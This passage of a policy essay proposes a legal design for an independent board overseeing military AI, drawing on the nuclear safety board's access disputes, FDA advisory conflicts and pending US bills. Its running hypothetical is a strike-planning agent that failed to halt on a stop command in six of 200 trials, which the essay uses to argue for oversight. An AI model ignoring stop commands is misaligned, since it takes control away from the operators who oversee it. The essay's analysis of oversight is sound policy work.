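None of this research compares similar agencies with and without a duty to answer, so nobody knows how much difference the duty makes by itself. The modest case for the duty is that it produces a dated, written decision that Congress, an inspector general or a later Secretary can use.

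### Empty answers and how to prevent them

Suppose the command replies to the AI board about the six failed trials by saying that it shares the board's concern, takes human control seriously and will keep improving the agent through its existing test programme. The reply is prompt and polite, but it commits nobody to any specific action, so the board could not check later whether the command had kept its word.

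The Energy Department has done this in more careful ways. It agreed with the Los Alamos letter and then did part of the work. It answered the tritium recommendation by pointing to projects already under way. In September 2025 it told the nuclear board that it shared the board's concern about the reliability of old mine hoists at an underground waste site, but disagreed that there was a safety problem. That may have been an honest engineering judgement, but it also matters legally because the board's recommendations concern safety. A military command could similarly describe the agent's failure to stop as a usability issue rather than a safety problem.

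The first protection is to require the agency to give reasons. It should have to say whether it disputes the evidence, accepts the evidence but considers the risk tolerable, or agrees that the risk is too high but prefers another remedy. The right follow-up depends on which answer it gives. If officials rely on work already under way, they should identify the project, its budget and its completion date. If they reclassify the problem, they should explain why the new label makes the recommended remedy unnecessary.

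The AI board's law should also require the agency to name an official responsible for each recommendation it accepts. Granholm did this in her letter accepting the Los Alamos recommendation, which named a manager at the nuclear agency. If that official leaves, the agency should have to name a replacement within a week. The head of the agency should personally sign any refusal, so that he or she at least has to hear about the finding. Gordon-Hagerty refused the tritium recommendation on the Secretary's behalf, so the Secretary never had to sign the decision himself.

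If the agency promises action, its answer needs to give dates for the main steps as well as for completion. If a deadline passes without a response, the law should treat the silence as a refusal. The board could then reaffirm its recommendation without waiting, and the chair would tell the congressional committees the next day. The agency could still refuse by doing nothing, but the delay would not keep the matter from Congress.

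The rule that the Energy Department made final in October 2020 suggests another clause: the agency head should have to answer an urgent recommendation before the system concerned enters service. This would not give the board a veto, because the agency head could reject the recommendation and field the system the same day. That matters after *Slaughter* because a power to block fielding would weaken the members' claim to protection from dismissal. In an emergency, the agency head would need to be able to field a system immediately and answer within seven days.

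A public list of unanswered and unfinished recommendations would track compliance with all these clauses in one place. The NTSB's database is a good model, particularly because the NTSB itself grades each response and decides when to close a recommendation. The AI board should have the same power. If the agency could close recommendations itself, the reply about the existing test programme would probably be enough to remove that recommendation from the list.

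The board should close an item only after checking that the repair works. The nuclear board did this with a 2019 recommendation about the Pantex weapons plant in Texas. The department reported in January 2024 that it had finished every action, but the board asked for a briefing on whether those actions had worked. It closed the recommendation in January 2025, almost six years after issuing it. For the strike-planning agent, the equivalent check would be a new set of trials with the stop command, which should take weeks.

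Classified work needs a version of the list that reveals very little. The public entry could contain a number, the agency's name, the date the answer was due and one of four labels: unanswered, refused, in progress or closed. The congressional committees would receive the full entry. The Pentagon may object that adversaries could learn something even from this, and it may be right about a few highly secret programmes. The law could let the Secretary withhold an agency's name if he or she explains why to the committees within seven days.

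The agency should also have to attach the list to its yearly budget request, as agencies already do with GAO's recommendations. The people who decide how much the agency can spend on AI would then see the unanswered items.

On the urgent timetable, the command would receive the report on the strike-planning agent on 4 March and have to answer by 11 March. If it refused, the board could reaffirm the recommendation by 14 March, and the Secretary would have to make a final decision by 21 March, 22 days before the agent was due to enter service. If the Secretary had still not responded, the public entry would read "unanswered", with the date beside it.

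## Preventing capture without losing access

A duty to answer the board is useful only if the board finds something that needs an answer. Its staff found the six failed trials because they read the command's test records. If the command had sent only a summary showing that the strike-planning agent passed 97 per cent of its 200 trials, the board might have written a favourable report that nobody had reason to cancel or shelve.

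A board with secure funding and a direct line to Congress can still be captured, because it depends on other people for information, clearances and staff, and its part-time members earn most of their living elsewhere.

### Three sources of pressure

The deploying agency has the most influence because it controls what the board needs every day. Its officials can narrow the board's questions, withhold raw logs, and delay the clearance of a member who criticizes the agency for months without refusing it. That member would have few places to appeal. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the body hearing federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of a clearance denial.

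Staff on loan from the agency know the systems and may cost the board nothing, but they will return to an office that decides their next promotion. Even an analyst loyal to the board might soften a sentence about a future boss. Members who want another term may do the same, so an agency can influence a panel by subtler means than DARPA used when it tried to pick JASON's members.

AI suppliers can influence the board through its members' other income. Few people understand frontier models well enough to review them, and many of them consult for AI companies, hold shares in them or hope to work for one. Federal criminal law bars executive-branch employees, including part-time advisers, from working on a particular matter that would affect their own finances or their employer's. But the official who appoints an advisory committee member can waive the ban by certifying that the need for the member's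 services outweighs the conflict. The ban doesn't cover the legislative branch, and it generally doesn't cover experts who work through a contractor, as JASON's members do. A consulting contract that ended last month can also fall outside it.

Suppliers may also help write the standards the board applies. In August 2026 the Energy Department revised 46 directives on how its laboratories and weapons plants operate, and cancelled four others. In a letter of 20 November, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), lawmakers asked the department's acting inspector general whether the contractors that run those sites had proposed or drafted any of the new wording. The lawmakers suspected undue influence but had not established it.

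Congressional patrons are the third source of pressure, and a board that is no longer funded through its sponsor's budget will depend on them more. A senator who protects the $12 million each year may want a study that helps a company in their state, or a critical report in time for a hearing. The board could require that any request from Congress come in writing from both the chair and the senior minority member of a committee, and publish a list of the requests it accepts. It would lose some goodwill and miss some useful questions that only one party wants to ask.

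### Order 140.1

The nuclear safety board had its own statute and appropriation when the Energy Department decided in 2018 to restrict what the board could see. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) gives the most detailed account of the dispute.

For years, department staff had followed a manual on working with the board, the first version of which the two agencies developed together in 1996. In April 2017 a council of the directors of the department's 17 national laboratories complained that the board had become the "de facto regulator" of all the department's operations, including work unrelated to national security. That September the deputy secretary approved a change in the department's relationship with the board, partly to cut costs at the laboratories. The department showed the board a draft of the new rules on 26 April 2018 and issued them as Order 140.1 on 14 May.

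The order narrowed the board's access in four main ways:

- The statute gave the board ready access to whatever "the Board considers necessary". The order left those words out, so the department would decide what was necessary.
- Officials could withhold drafts and keep the board out of meetings where staff were still working towards a decision.
- The order exempted facilities where, by the department's own classification, an accident would have only local consequences or less.
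- It defined the public as people beyond the site boundary, which excluded the workers inside.

The board's staff estimated that the order could limit its oversight to 29 per cent of the department's defence nuclear facilities (DNFSB, 2018). The board would have had no role at the underground waste site in New Mexico.

The effects on daily work were less dramatic but still serious. Since 1993 the board's staff had attended the meetings at the Pantex weapons plant where experts debate the safety of work on nuclear explosives, but officials now shut them out of the deliberations. Some contractors no longer knew whether they could talk to the board's inspectors without a government official in the room. At the Savannah River site in South Carolina, the nuclear agency's office had five senior managers review every document before it went to the board's headquarters. That office's median response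 time rose noticeably, although it had received only about 550 requests since the start of 2017. Another department office at the same site let contractors reply directly and dealt with most of its 3,700 requests.

All four sitting members of the board approved a letter of protest in September 2018. DNFSB (2018) objected that the statute let the board, not the department, decide what the board needed to see. The board also explained that drafts matter because Congress wanted its views on a new building before the department had settled the design. Local governments near the sites wanted the department to pause the order and take comments (Energy Communities Alliance, *ECA publishes letter to DOE regarding new policy on DNFSB*, 2018). In a public comment, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2018) called the restrictions improper.

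The department replied that the order gave instructions only to its own staff and took nothing away from the board. Officials said the old manual had blurred the line between the department, which owns and regulates the plants, and an outside adviser. They had a point about the manual, which said the board could accept or reject the department's implementation plans, a power the statute does not give it.

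The department's position on workers was much weaker. Since 1990 it had accepted at least seven of the board's recommendations on worker safety without questioning the board's authority to make them. GAO concluded that several parts of the order conflicted with the statute and that the department had not given a reasoned explanation for abandoning its long-standing practice.

### What Congress changed in 2019

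Congress settled most of these arguments in the defence authorization act of December 2019. The U.S. Code's *Responsibilities of Secretary of Energy* now requires "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, people and information the board considers necessary, whatever hazard category the department has given a facility. The Secretary may deny information only to a person who lacks the right clearance or doesn't need the information for their duties. If the Secretary denies a written request, the board must receive written notice. The board and the department must both report such denials to Congress twice a year. The act also confirmed that the board's mission covers workers and that it may see internal deliberations, which it must not disclose.

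The department issued a revised version, Order 140.1A, in June 2020, without the provisions GAO had criticised. By then Dan Brouillette, who had written the original order as deputy secretary, was running the department, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB Urges Staff to Delve Deeper Into Nuke Sites* (2020). The two agencies signed a memorandum of understanding in 2022 on how they would work together.

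For several years the amendment seemed to work. The board had no denials of access to report for the first half of 2022 (ExchangeMonitor, *DOE green-lighted DNFSB access to nuclear sites in first half of 2022*, 2022) or the first half of 2025 (the board's July 2025 letter to Congress).

The law has no deadline for answering a request, so officials can withhold information without formally denying it. During 2025 the board's staff tried for five months to discuss fire protection at an underground laboratory in Nevada. While the staff waited, the nuclear agency's leaders conditionally approved an exemption from the fire safety requirements that the staff wanted to discuss. The board described the episode in its January 2026 report to Congress, but also had to state that the Secretary had not formally denied anything.

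### The restrictions of 2026

On 10 March 2026 two senior department officials below the Secretary sent field offices a memo that revived much of the 2018 position. They told staff not to give the board draft standards or "executive deliberative information". Anyone unsure whether a request was within the board's authority was to withhold the information and refer the request to headquarters. The memo was to override any conflicting order, and so it set aside parts of one that the department had rewritten to comply with an act of Congress.

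The officials argued that the board only advises, that some of its staff had asked for more than the law allows, and that the department must protect the President's and the Secretary's privileges. Advisers can overreach, and some of the disputed meetings did cover non-nuclear buildings. But the memo used the statute selectively. It noted that the board's functions exclude the safety of atomic weapons and omitted the next sentence, which gives the board any information on atomic weapons that it needs for its other work. DNFSB (2026) pointed out the omission to the Secretary on 29 April and asked for a reply within 30 days.

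The Secretary had not replied by 10 July, when DNFSB (2026) told Congress that its access problems were "the most significant in its history". The department had explicitly denied eight requests in six months. In one case, it withheld the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from nuclear safety rules at Pantex because the reviews were for internal use. The board also counted requests left unanswered for months as "constructive" denials, a category that doesn't appear in the statute. It could not complete a review of the electrical testers that protect nuclear explosives at Pantex from stray current.

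Some of the information the department withdrew had come to the board through long-standing practice and the 2022 agreement. The nuclear agency stopped letting the board's staff listen to a regular safety call with its sites. It still sent the slides, but they left out much of the discussion. The Nevada office removed the board's staff from its distribution list for routine reports without telling them, and later resumed sending the reports with passages blacked out. Neugeboren (2026) was still reporting on the dispute in late November in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access to Nevada's nuclear site*.

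The board has lost access, but its loud protests suggest that it has not been captured. Still, an adviser who has to argue over every document may start asking only for those that officials will hand over. The hypothetical AI board's law should therefore explicitly grant access to routine meetings, databases and draft test plans, and state that no internal order or memo can narrow that right.

### Conflict inside the nuclear board

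While the nuclear board was defending its access in 2018, it also had serious internal problems. Two outside assessments that year, by the National Academy of Public Administration and an inspector general, found that it had become less effective in dealing with Congress and the department, mainly because of a "divisive and dysfunctional relationship" among its members. In a staff survey for 2017, the score for engagement and satisfaction was about 39 out of 100.

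GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) found that the board had since fully addressed 36 of 41 recommendations from GAO and the two outside assessors, and partly addressed the other five. The survey score had risen to 70 by 2024. That is a real recovery, but acting on recommendations about procedures and planning doesn't prove that the board's technical advice improved.

The members' independence had not helped them work well together. Nobody at the Energy Department had the power to order them to stop feuding, nor should anyone have had it. But someone outside still had to notice the problem and document it.

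The same 2019 act that strengthened the board's access also restricted members from staying on after their terms ended, so that members who would not cooperate would eventually leave. This remedy later caused a new problem. A member may now stay only to preserve a quorum, and the board lost its quorum in January 2025, so another member whose term ended that October could not stay. The board has had one member since, and some department officials have cited the missing quorum as a reason not to answer its requests.

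Replacing members is slow because the President must nominate them and the Senate must confirm them. Each five-year term starts when the previous one expires, even if the seat is empty, so the newest member had lost nearly two years of her term when she took office. She cannot serve a second term.

A single term of six or seven years would remove AI board members' temptation to please whoever makes reappointments. Each term should start when the member takes office. A departing member should be able to stay for up to a year until a successor arrives, whether or not the board has a quorum.

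### How close the board should be

Officials who want a close relationship can cite the Pantex plant as an example. Order 140.1 omitted the old manual's instructions on when department staff should consult the board while planning a response to a recommendation, and the department planned its response to a 2019 recommendation about the plant without talking to the board's staff. The board found that the plan missed the recommendation's purpose, reissued the recommendation and held a public meeting. The department then had to write a second plan, which the board accepted, crediting frequent discussions between the two staffs. An official at the plant told GAO that earlier contact would have saved work.

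A formal, distant relationship would harm an AI board even more. Test logs are hard to interpret unless somebody explains how the operators ran the trials, and the command may change the model before it answers a written question. Engineers are also more likely to mention a worrying result to someone they see every week. If the board understands the command's deadlines, it can recommend a fix that the command has time to make.

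Evidence for keeping a distance comes from the committees that advise the Food and Drug Administration on medicines. In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter compared the financial ties and votes of nearly 1,400 members between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only financial ties were to the company seeking approval had about one and a half times the usual odds of voting in its favour. Members who sat on that company's advisory boards and no competitor's had about five times the usual odds. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no such bias.

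An earlier study by Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006), *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings*, found only a weak relationship between conflicts and votes. Excluding members with conflicts would not have changed the result of any meeting they studied. Conflicts may therefore sway individuals more often than whole committees, at least where most members have no tie to the company concerned. Neither study measures influence before the vote, when a respected member with a conflict may persuade others. They also provide little evidence about dependence on a government agency, which is the greater danger for an AI board.

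On this evidence, a member who consults only for the company behind the strike-planning agent is a bigger risk than one who consults for several rivals. The second member could still favour the whole industry, for example by underestimating the case for not using AI at all.

The board can work closely with the command in some ways and keep its distance in others. In April 2020 the nuclear agency let the safety board's staff back into the Pantex deliberations on a trial basis, only as observers. The AI board's staff could likewise attend the command's weekly test meetings and read its drafts without helping to design the agent or approving the test plan. Staff who help design something end up reviewing their own work. The command should have no say in who the staff are, what they investigate or whether the board keeps them.

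### A checklist for the drafter

1. **Access with a deadline.** The board decides what it needs, and the agency has ten days to provide it, or two days if the members have voted to call the matter urgent. Only the head of the agency may refuse, in writing and for reasons listed in the law. As with recommendations, silence counts as a refusal that the chair reports to Congress the next day. The U.S. Code's *Additional Provisions with Respect to the Department of Energy* provides a precedent: an Energy Secretary who bars the department's inspector general from certain secret material must explain why within seven days. The right should continue if the board loses its quorum. It must also extend to suppliers. At the nuclear plants, contractors have to cooperate with the safety board only as far as their contracts provide or they agree, so every AI contract should require access to the supplier's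 test records. The agency will have to spend staff time on requests, more people will see sensitive drafts, and some suppliers will charge more or decline to bid.

2. **Clearances from another department.** The Energy Secretary grants the clearances that the nuclear board's people need in order to inspect the Secretary's own department. For the AI board, a department that it doesn't review should process clearances and decide on them, and the deploying agency should have to accept the result. The law should also reserve a fixed number of places for the board in the most restricted programmes, which have their own access lists. Processing can take many months, and an outside department may not understand a programme's particular risks. A President determined to keep someone out could probably still do so.

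3. **Several client agencies.** Besides the income, regular work for other agencies gives the board other sources of data to compare with the command's. But it takes up time. If outside studies occupied a fifth of the staff, only 16 of the 20 would be left to examine the command's systems.

4. **Disclosure and recusal.** Members should declare all income, shares, research funding and job talks involving AI companies or the agencies they review, covering the previous three years. The board should publish as much of this as security allows. A member with a tie to the supplier should leave the room for that study, and any waiver should need a vote of the other members. These rules will put off some of the best-qualified people. They also threaten the quorum: if three of the nine members step aside, two absences would leave only four, one short of the five needed. The law could provide two cleared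 alternates to fill the gap.

5. **A limit on loaned staff.** No more than two of the twenty staff should be on loan at once, and neither should work on systems from their home office. The board's chair should write their performance reviews. If an employee costs $300,000 a year including overheads, replacing four free loans with direct hires would cost $1.2 million, a tenth of the budget. The board would also lose some up-to-date knowledge of how the command works.

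6. **Outside review.** Reviewers whom neither the agency nor a supplier chooses should examine the board in its third and sixth years, before GAO's review in the eighth. They should interview former members and staff, compare drafts with final reports, and check who proposed each study. At an assumed $400,000 each, the two reviews would cost less than 1 per cent of the board's spending over ten years. A hostile official could quote their criticisms as a reason to close it. The nuclear board's experience suggests taking that risk, because outside assessors described its internal problems plainly and most of the repairs followed.

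## Testing a complete design against hostile moves

Each clause proposed so far protects against one kind of threat, so an official who wants to silence a board can look for one its drafters missed. Three complete versions of the $12 million AI board, each with nine members and twenty staff, show how the clauses work together.

### Three complete designs

| | Contract panel | Executive board | Legislative body |
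|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Umbrella contract with a non-profit company, open to four agencies | Small agency that Congress creates by law | Office of Congress, also created by law |
| Term | Five years | Ten years, plus one two-year extension | Same as the executive board |
| Members | Choose their own successors | The President appoints them for single six-year terms and may remove them only for cause | The four party leaders in Congress appoint two each, and those eight choose the ninth |
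| Money | $7 million management order from the sponsor, plus ten studies at $500,000 each | Separate appropriation, available for two years | Same terms, but in the bill that funds Congress |
| Reports go to | The agency that ordered the study | The Secretary and six congressional committees on the same day | Same as the executive board |
| Duty to reply | None | 30 days, or seven if urgent, then a plan with dates | Same as the executive board |

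The Pentagon's research office sponsors the contract panel and orders four of its ten studies. The Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and an intelligence agency order two each. All four have signed an agreement that requires the sponsor to give 90 days' notice before leaving and lets another agency take over the management order. This version needs no new law, so it could start work within months.

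The other two need an act of Congress, but they come with a legal right to receive test records within ten days and a public list of unanswered recommendations. Congress can require an agency to respond to a legislative body as well as an executive one, as it already does with GAO.

### Six moves against each design

Suppose each move comes on 1 October, the first day of the fiscal year. The panel's management order runs until 28 February, and the other two bodies have each saved $3 million. The table shows how long each body could keep working and who would find out.

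| Move | Contract panel | Executive board | Legislative body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor drops the contract | Five months; the other clients | No contract to drop | No contract to drop |
| White House withholds funds | Five months; perhaps nobody outside the agencies | Three months, or none if the President withholds the savings too; GAO and the appropriations committees | Carries on |
| President dismisses members | Carries on | Cannot approve reports from that day; Congress | Carries on |
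| Agency classifies a finding and does not answer | Carries on, but the finding is lost; nobody outside the client | Carries on; six committees and, in outline, the public | Same as the executive board |
| Agency accepts a finding and does nothing | Carries on; nobody, unless a client pays for a follow-up | Carries on; six committees at the first missed date | Same, if the agency provides records |
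| Congress cuts the line | No line to cut | Three months; everyone | Three months; everyone |

Only the contract panel can lose a sponsor. If the research office decides not to renew, the other three agencies have five months to find $7 million, or about $2.3 million each. Each already spends $1 million on studies, and an agency that wants two studies a year may well refuse to add that much. The sponsor could also terminate the contract for convenience, and the other agencies could not sue over the 90 days' notice. The nearest equivalent for the executive board is a department that stops renting it secure rooms. The notice clause would then give the board 90 days to move and to tell Congress why it had to move.

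Having several clients gives the panel less protection against the White House, because all four agencies work for the same President. The White House budget office could tell them to stop ordering work from the panel. No law sets the money aside for the panel, so the agencies could spend it on something else and GAO would have no impoundment to report. The executive board would run out of money sooner, but Congress would be warned in mid-October, because the chair reports any instalment that is more than 15 days late. The board's savings would last until the end of December. The White House budget office does not release Congress's own money, so the legislative body could carry on unless its entire funding bill failed.

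Dismissals do the most damage to the executive board, because losing five of its nine members leaves it without a quorum. Courts might not uphold the for-cause clause, and the letter explaining the dismissals to Congress does not reinstate the members.

The law could change the quorum rule to let a majority of the members still in office approve reports, as long as at least three remain. The President would then have to dismiss seven members instead of five to stop the board from issuing reports. A minimum of one would be too low, because a President could keep a single friendly member to speak for the whole board.

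The President cannot dismiss members of the other two bodies but could withdraw their security clearances, since the executive branch grants clearances in all three designs. Members who lost their clearances could no longer read the test records. The law could require the President to send the reasons to the intelligence committees within seven days. As with dismissals, this would reveal the withdrawal but not prevent it.

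Suppose the command classifies the finding about the six failed trials and doesn't reply. All three bodies stay open, but the contract panel's report went only to the client that ordered the study, so the panel's other clients may never hear of the finding. With either of the other designs, the six committees already have the report when the command's seven days run out. The chair reports the next day that the command hasn't replied, and the failure to reply goes on the public list.

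An agency that accepts a recommendation and then does nothing is harder to catch. If the executive board sends an ordinary draft on 1 October, the command's plan is due by 15 December and the work by 14 April. The committees are alerted if the command misses a date. Even if it meets every date on paper, the staff need access to new trials to check the repair. The contract panel would need a client to pay another $500,000 for that check. The command's own department is the client best placed to order it, but has the least interest in a bad result.

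Congress can punish this kind of delay if it knows about it. Section 219 of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the Senate committee's defence authorization bill for fiscal year 2027, would hold back 15 per cent of the Pentagon research office's travel money until the Secretary delivers a strategy and plan that the 2023 defence act required and a report that a Senate committee had requested. Congress can also turn advice into a legal order. The Senate bill has a section on carrying out the transport safety board's recommendations to the Pentagon, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has two on GAO's recommendations about the F-35. A dated list of unfinished recommendations would help committees choose which to turn into legal orders next.

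The last hostile move is for Congress to cut funding. The contract panel is the safest, because Congress would have to find out about it and ban spending on it by name. If Congress ended funding for the other two bodies, they could run on savings for three months. The final report would take 60 days, leaving about a month for anything else. If Congress instead halved the appropriation to $6 million, that money and the savings would together last nine months at the usual rate of spending. The legislative body is more exposed than the executive board because, like the Office of Technology Assessment, it has no President or department to ask Congress to restore its funding.

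### Which protections depend on others

A finding leads to a repair only if every earlier step works. The staff need records to find the problem, and they need to be paid while they look. The members need a quorum to approve the report. Somebody outside the command has to receive it, and the command has to answer. Afterward, the staff need records again to check the repair.

Suppose each of these six steps works 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Only 53 per cent of findings would get through all six. Making one step certain would raise the figure to 59 per cent, while bringing every step up to 95 per cent would raise it to 74 per cent. A drafter with limited bargaining power should therefore seek a decent clause for every step before trying to perfect any one of them.

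The failures would tend to happen at the same time. In a single week, a President could withhold the board's money, dismiss members and tell the command not to share its records with the board. The board would then fail in the kind of dispute Congress created it to handle, even if it worked well in quiet years.

The best remedy is a backup that the President does not control. The executive board's statute could require that its files and list of open recommendations go to GAO if the board goes 30 days without a quorum or without money. GAO would keep the list up to date and follow up on missing responses. A command could then no longer escape a deadline by waiting for the board to collapse, although new reviews would suffer because GAO would not have the board's specialists.

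The design has smaller dependencies that are easy to overlook. The savings exist only if the appropriation lasts two years and the chair can decide when to commit it. The 90-day notice is useful only if a committee that receives it wants to act.

### Which protections conflict

The legislative body's distance from the command makes it hard to silence but slow to learn anything, even with the same right to records as the executive board. If a study needs twelve rounds of questions and the command takes the full ten days to answer each, four months pass before the staff can write their findings. Staff who attended the command's weekly test meetings could avoid much of that delay, but the command is more likely to invite people from an executive board than investigators from Congress.

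A visible budget line has a similar drawback, because the line that lets supporters see a cut also shows opponents where to make one. Congress would find the contract panel hard to cut, but an agency could easily drop it quietly. A $12 million line would attract less attention in the defence spending bill than in the much smaller bill that funds Congress. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft of the defence bill, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), provides $56 billion for the Army's military pay alone, about 4,700 times the board's budget. The executive board's appropriation could go in the defence bill, as long as the text pays the money to the board and not to the Secretary.

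Giving the body more power can also make its members easier to dismiss. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, would create an independent agency that licenses AI developers and can order the shutdown of dangerous models. Its commissioners would serve staggered terms and be roughly balanced between the parties. Companies would have to obey the agency, so it would not need a duty to reply. But licensing is plainly executive work, so after *Slaughter* a President could almost certainly dismiss the commissioners at will. Fees from the companies it regulates would fund the agency, which would avoid annual budget cuts but make it depend on the industry.

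If the board's main opponent is the deploying agency, the executive version with the GAO backup is the best of the three. It is near enough to the command to get good information, and the command cannot shut it down. If the White House is the more likely opponent, the legislative body is safer, though its access is slower. The contract panel makes sense as a start while Congress debates a law.

### Current bills and proposals

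None of the main American proposals now under discussion would create a board like these. Several concern the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department office that tests AI models under voluntary agreements with their developers. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute, and the department renamed it in 2025. The office has no founding statute, so it is as easy to close as a discretionary committee.

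The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) is the bill that has advanced furthest. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), and no later vote is known. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, also leads a much broader draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), with Representative Lori Trahan. In July a separate House bill took up that draft's proposals for audits and transparency reports from AI developers, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026).

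The Senate has its own bill to authorize the centre, announced in February in the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026). The bill would add GAO and inspector general audits, according to congress.wiki's unofficial summary, *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). Another bill, still in committee according to BillTrack50's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), would also establish the centre by law.

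The defence acts deal with the Pentagon's own advisers. Section 1535 of the 2026 act, which became law in December 2025, created an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two versions of the 2027 act in mid-October 2026, when the full House had passed its bill but only a committee had approved the Senate's. No final version is known as of early December.

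The table adds two proposals from outside government, both by the Federation of American Scientists. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a much larger CAISI. The other is a plan for research centres to test models under Executive Order 14409.

| Text | Term | Money | Who receives reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Ends five years after enactment | Authorizes $20 million a year for 2027–2032 | White House security and science offices; a yearly report to two committees |
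| Larger CAISI (Federation of American Scientists) | Five years, then permanent for core work | Own line item; $67–155 million a year, after $155–275 million to set up | The President and the National Security Council; a yearly report to Congress |
| Research centres as testers (Federation of American Scientists) | Existing agreements, or a one-year pilot | Pentagon task orders | The sponsoring agency |
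| 2026 defence act, section 1535 | Due to start by 1 April 2026 | No separate sum in the published summary | The Pentagon's leaders; Congress by 31 January 2027 |
| Senate 2027 bill, section 221 (science and technology board) | No end date | No set sum | The Secretary, through the under secretary for research |
| Senate 2027 bill, section 213 (JASON) | No fixed contract length | Overheads, which other agencies may share | No change |

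None of the texts in the table requires an agency to respond to a recommendation, so a finding that the agency ignores would have no more effect than it does under the contract panel.

### How the Commerce Department's centre would fare

The House committee's bill would stop the Commerce Secretary from quietly closing the centre, but it offers little other protection. Congress appropriated "up to $10 million" for the centre in 2026, which sets a maximum but no minimum. The bill would authorize $20 million but would not appropriate any money. Obernolte called $20 million insufficient and proposed an amendment to authorize $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. His broader draft with Trahan would authorize $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop.

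The Commerce Secretary, acting through an under secretary, would appoint the director, and the bill does not restrict removal. A hostile administration would have to dismiss one person, compared with seven executive board members under the revised quorum rule. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) describes the same appointment method in the broader draft.

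The bill's best feature lets the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council, so the Commerce Department can't hold them back. Congress would learn much less. The Secretary, not the director, writes the yearly report to the science and commerce committees. It covers the centre's budget, goals and staffing as well as trends in AI, but doesn't have to include individual findings. The director can choose whether to publish an evaluation, but needs a developer's consent to release any information the developer supplied.

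The centre would also have trouble reviewing the strike-planning agent. The bill lets the director evaluate any AI system he or she considers relevant, and requires consultation with the Secretary of Defense. But it gives the centre no right to the command's test records, so the centre could test the commercial model inside the agent without seeing how the agent behaves in the command's software.

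The Federation's larger centre would be better funded, with money that lasts several years. The plan also calls for a GAO review after three years and a separate scientific review by the National Academies. The director could put warnings in the President's daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings of senior security officials. These powers are strong if the President wants to listen. Otherwise a warning can stay in the White House, so the plan should also require a copy to go to the intelligence committees. A budget of up to $155 million would also be a much larger target for cuts than the present $10 million.

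### How the independent testers would fare

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that a research centre test each model in an isolated environment and keep complete logs. For every standard, the centre would report whether the model exceeds the threshold, or that the result is undetermined. The NSA director would then make the final decision. The Federation takes this division of labour from the government's scheme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors test the services and agency officials decide whether to accept the risk.

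The logs are a strong protection because a later investigator could check the result. But the report goes only to the sponsor, and the director could overrule it without telling anyone else. A second weakness is harder to fix. The limits on outside work that keep AI companies' money out of the centres also make it harder for a centre to find other clients if the Pentagon stops placing orders.

Whenever the NSA director departs from a centre's verdict, the director should have to send written reasons to the intelligence committees within seven days. This small addition would make the scheme much harder to abuse. The director would keep the final say, and Congress would know which decisions to ask about.

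### How the Pentagon's committees would fare

The steering committee in the 2026 act consists of the Pentagon's own leaders, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025), so it would not count as outside advice. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) summarises its duties as meeting every quarter, setting policy on adopting AI, and studying the risks and what adversaries are doing. Senior officials can act on their own conclusions, which an outside board can't. But they are also accountable for the speed of deployment, and no one on the committee is independent of the Secretary. LawAI, a legal research group, identifies four other provisions of the act that bear on AI oversight, including a framework for assessing models and rules on autonomous weapons waivers,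 but none of them creates an outside board.

Section 221 of the Senate's 2027 bill comes closer. It would write the merged Science, Technology, and Innovation Board into permanent law, so the Secretary could no longer abolish it or let its charter lapse. The Pentagon would still control everything else. The board would advise "in response to taskings", so officials could silence it by assigning it none. The under secretary for research would provide its staff and pass on its reports. Members would serve for one to four years, subject to annual renewal, so an official could let a difficult member's appointment lapse instead of dismissing them.

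An AI panel inside that board would have even less freedom. Officials would have to approve its creation and terms of reference in writing, and it could report only to the full board. The finding about the six failed trials would have to pass through the board and the under secretary before reaching the Secretary, and the bill gives Congress no right to see it.

Section 213 would by law move JASON's sponsorship from the acquisition office back to the research office, which dropped the panel in 2019. It would also let the Pentagon arrange for regular clients to pay a proportional share of the overheads. In the hypothetical contract panel, the sponsor orders 40 per cent of the studies, so it would pay $2.8 million of the $7 million and the other three agencies would pay $1.4 million each. The smaller bill would give the sponsor less reason to leave, but the arrangement is optional, and if the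 sponsor left anyway, each of the others would have to pay about $900,000 more.

Both 2027 bills focus more on using AI than on reviewing it independently. The Senate bill has sections on deploying AI agents "at scale and speed" and on human oversight of the use of force. The House Armed Services Committee proposed a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. The House bill does include a section on the test office's deputy directors, whose posts Hegseth's 2025 order removed.

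The negotiators could bring section 221 much closer to the executive board by letting the board choose its own studies, giving members single six-year terms, and requiring an answer to each recommendation within 30 days. A binding line in the defence spending bill would have to come separately, and that bill was still a committee draft in mid-November.

If the negotiators will accept only one change, the board's reports should go to the armed services, intelligence and appropriations committees on the same day as to the Secretary. Congress can't ask about a report it doesn't know exists, but it can already get around the limit on taskings by ordering a study in law, as section 1623 of the Senate bill does for software on classified networks.
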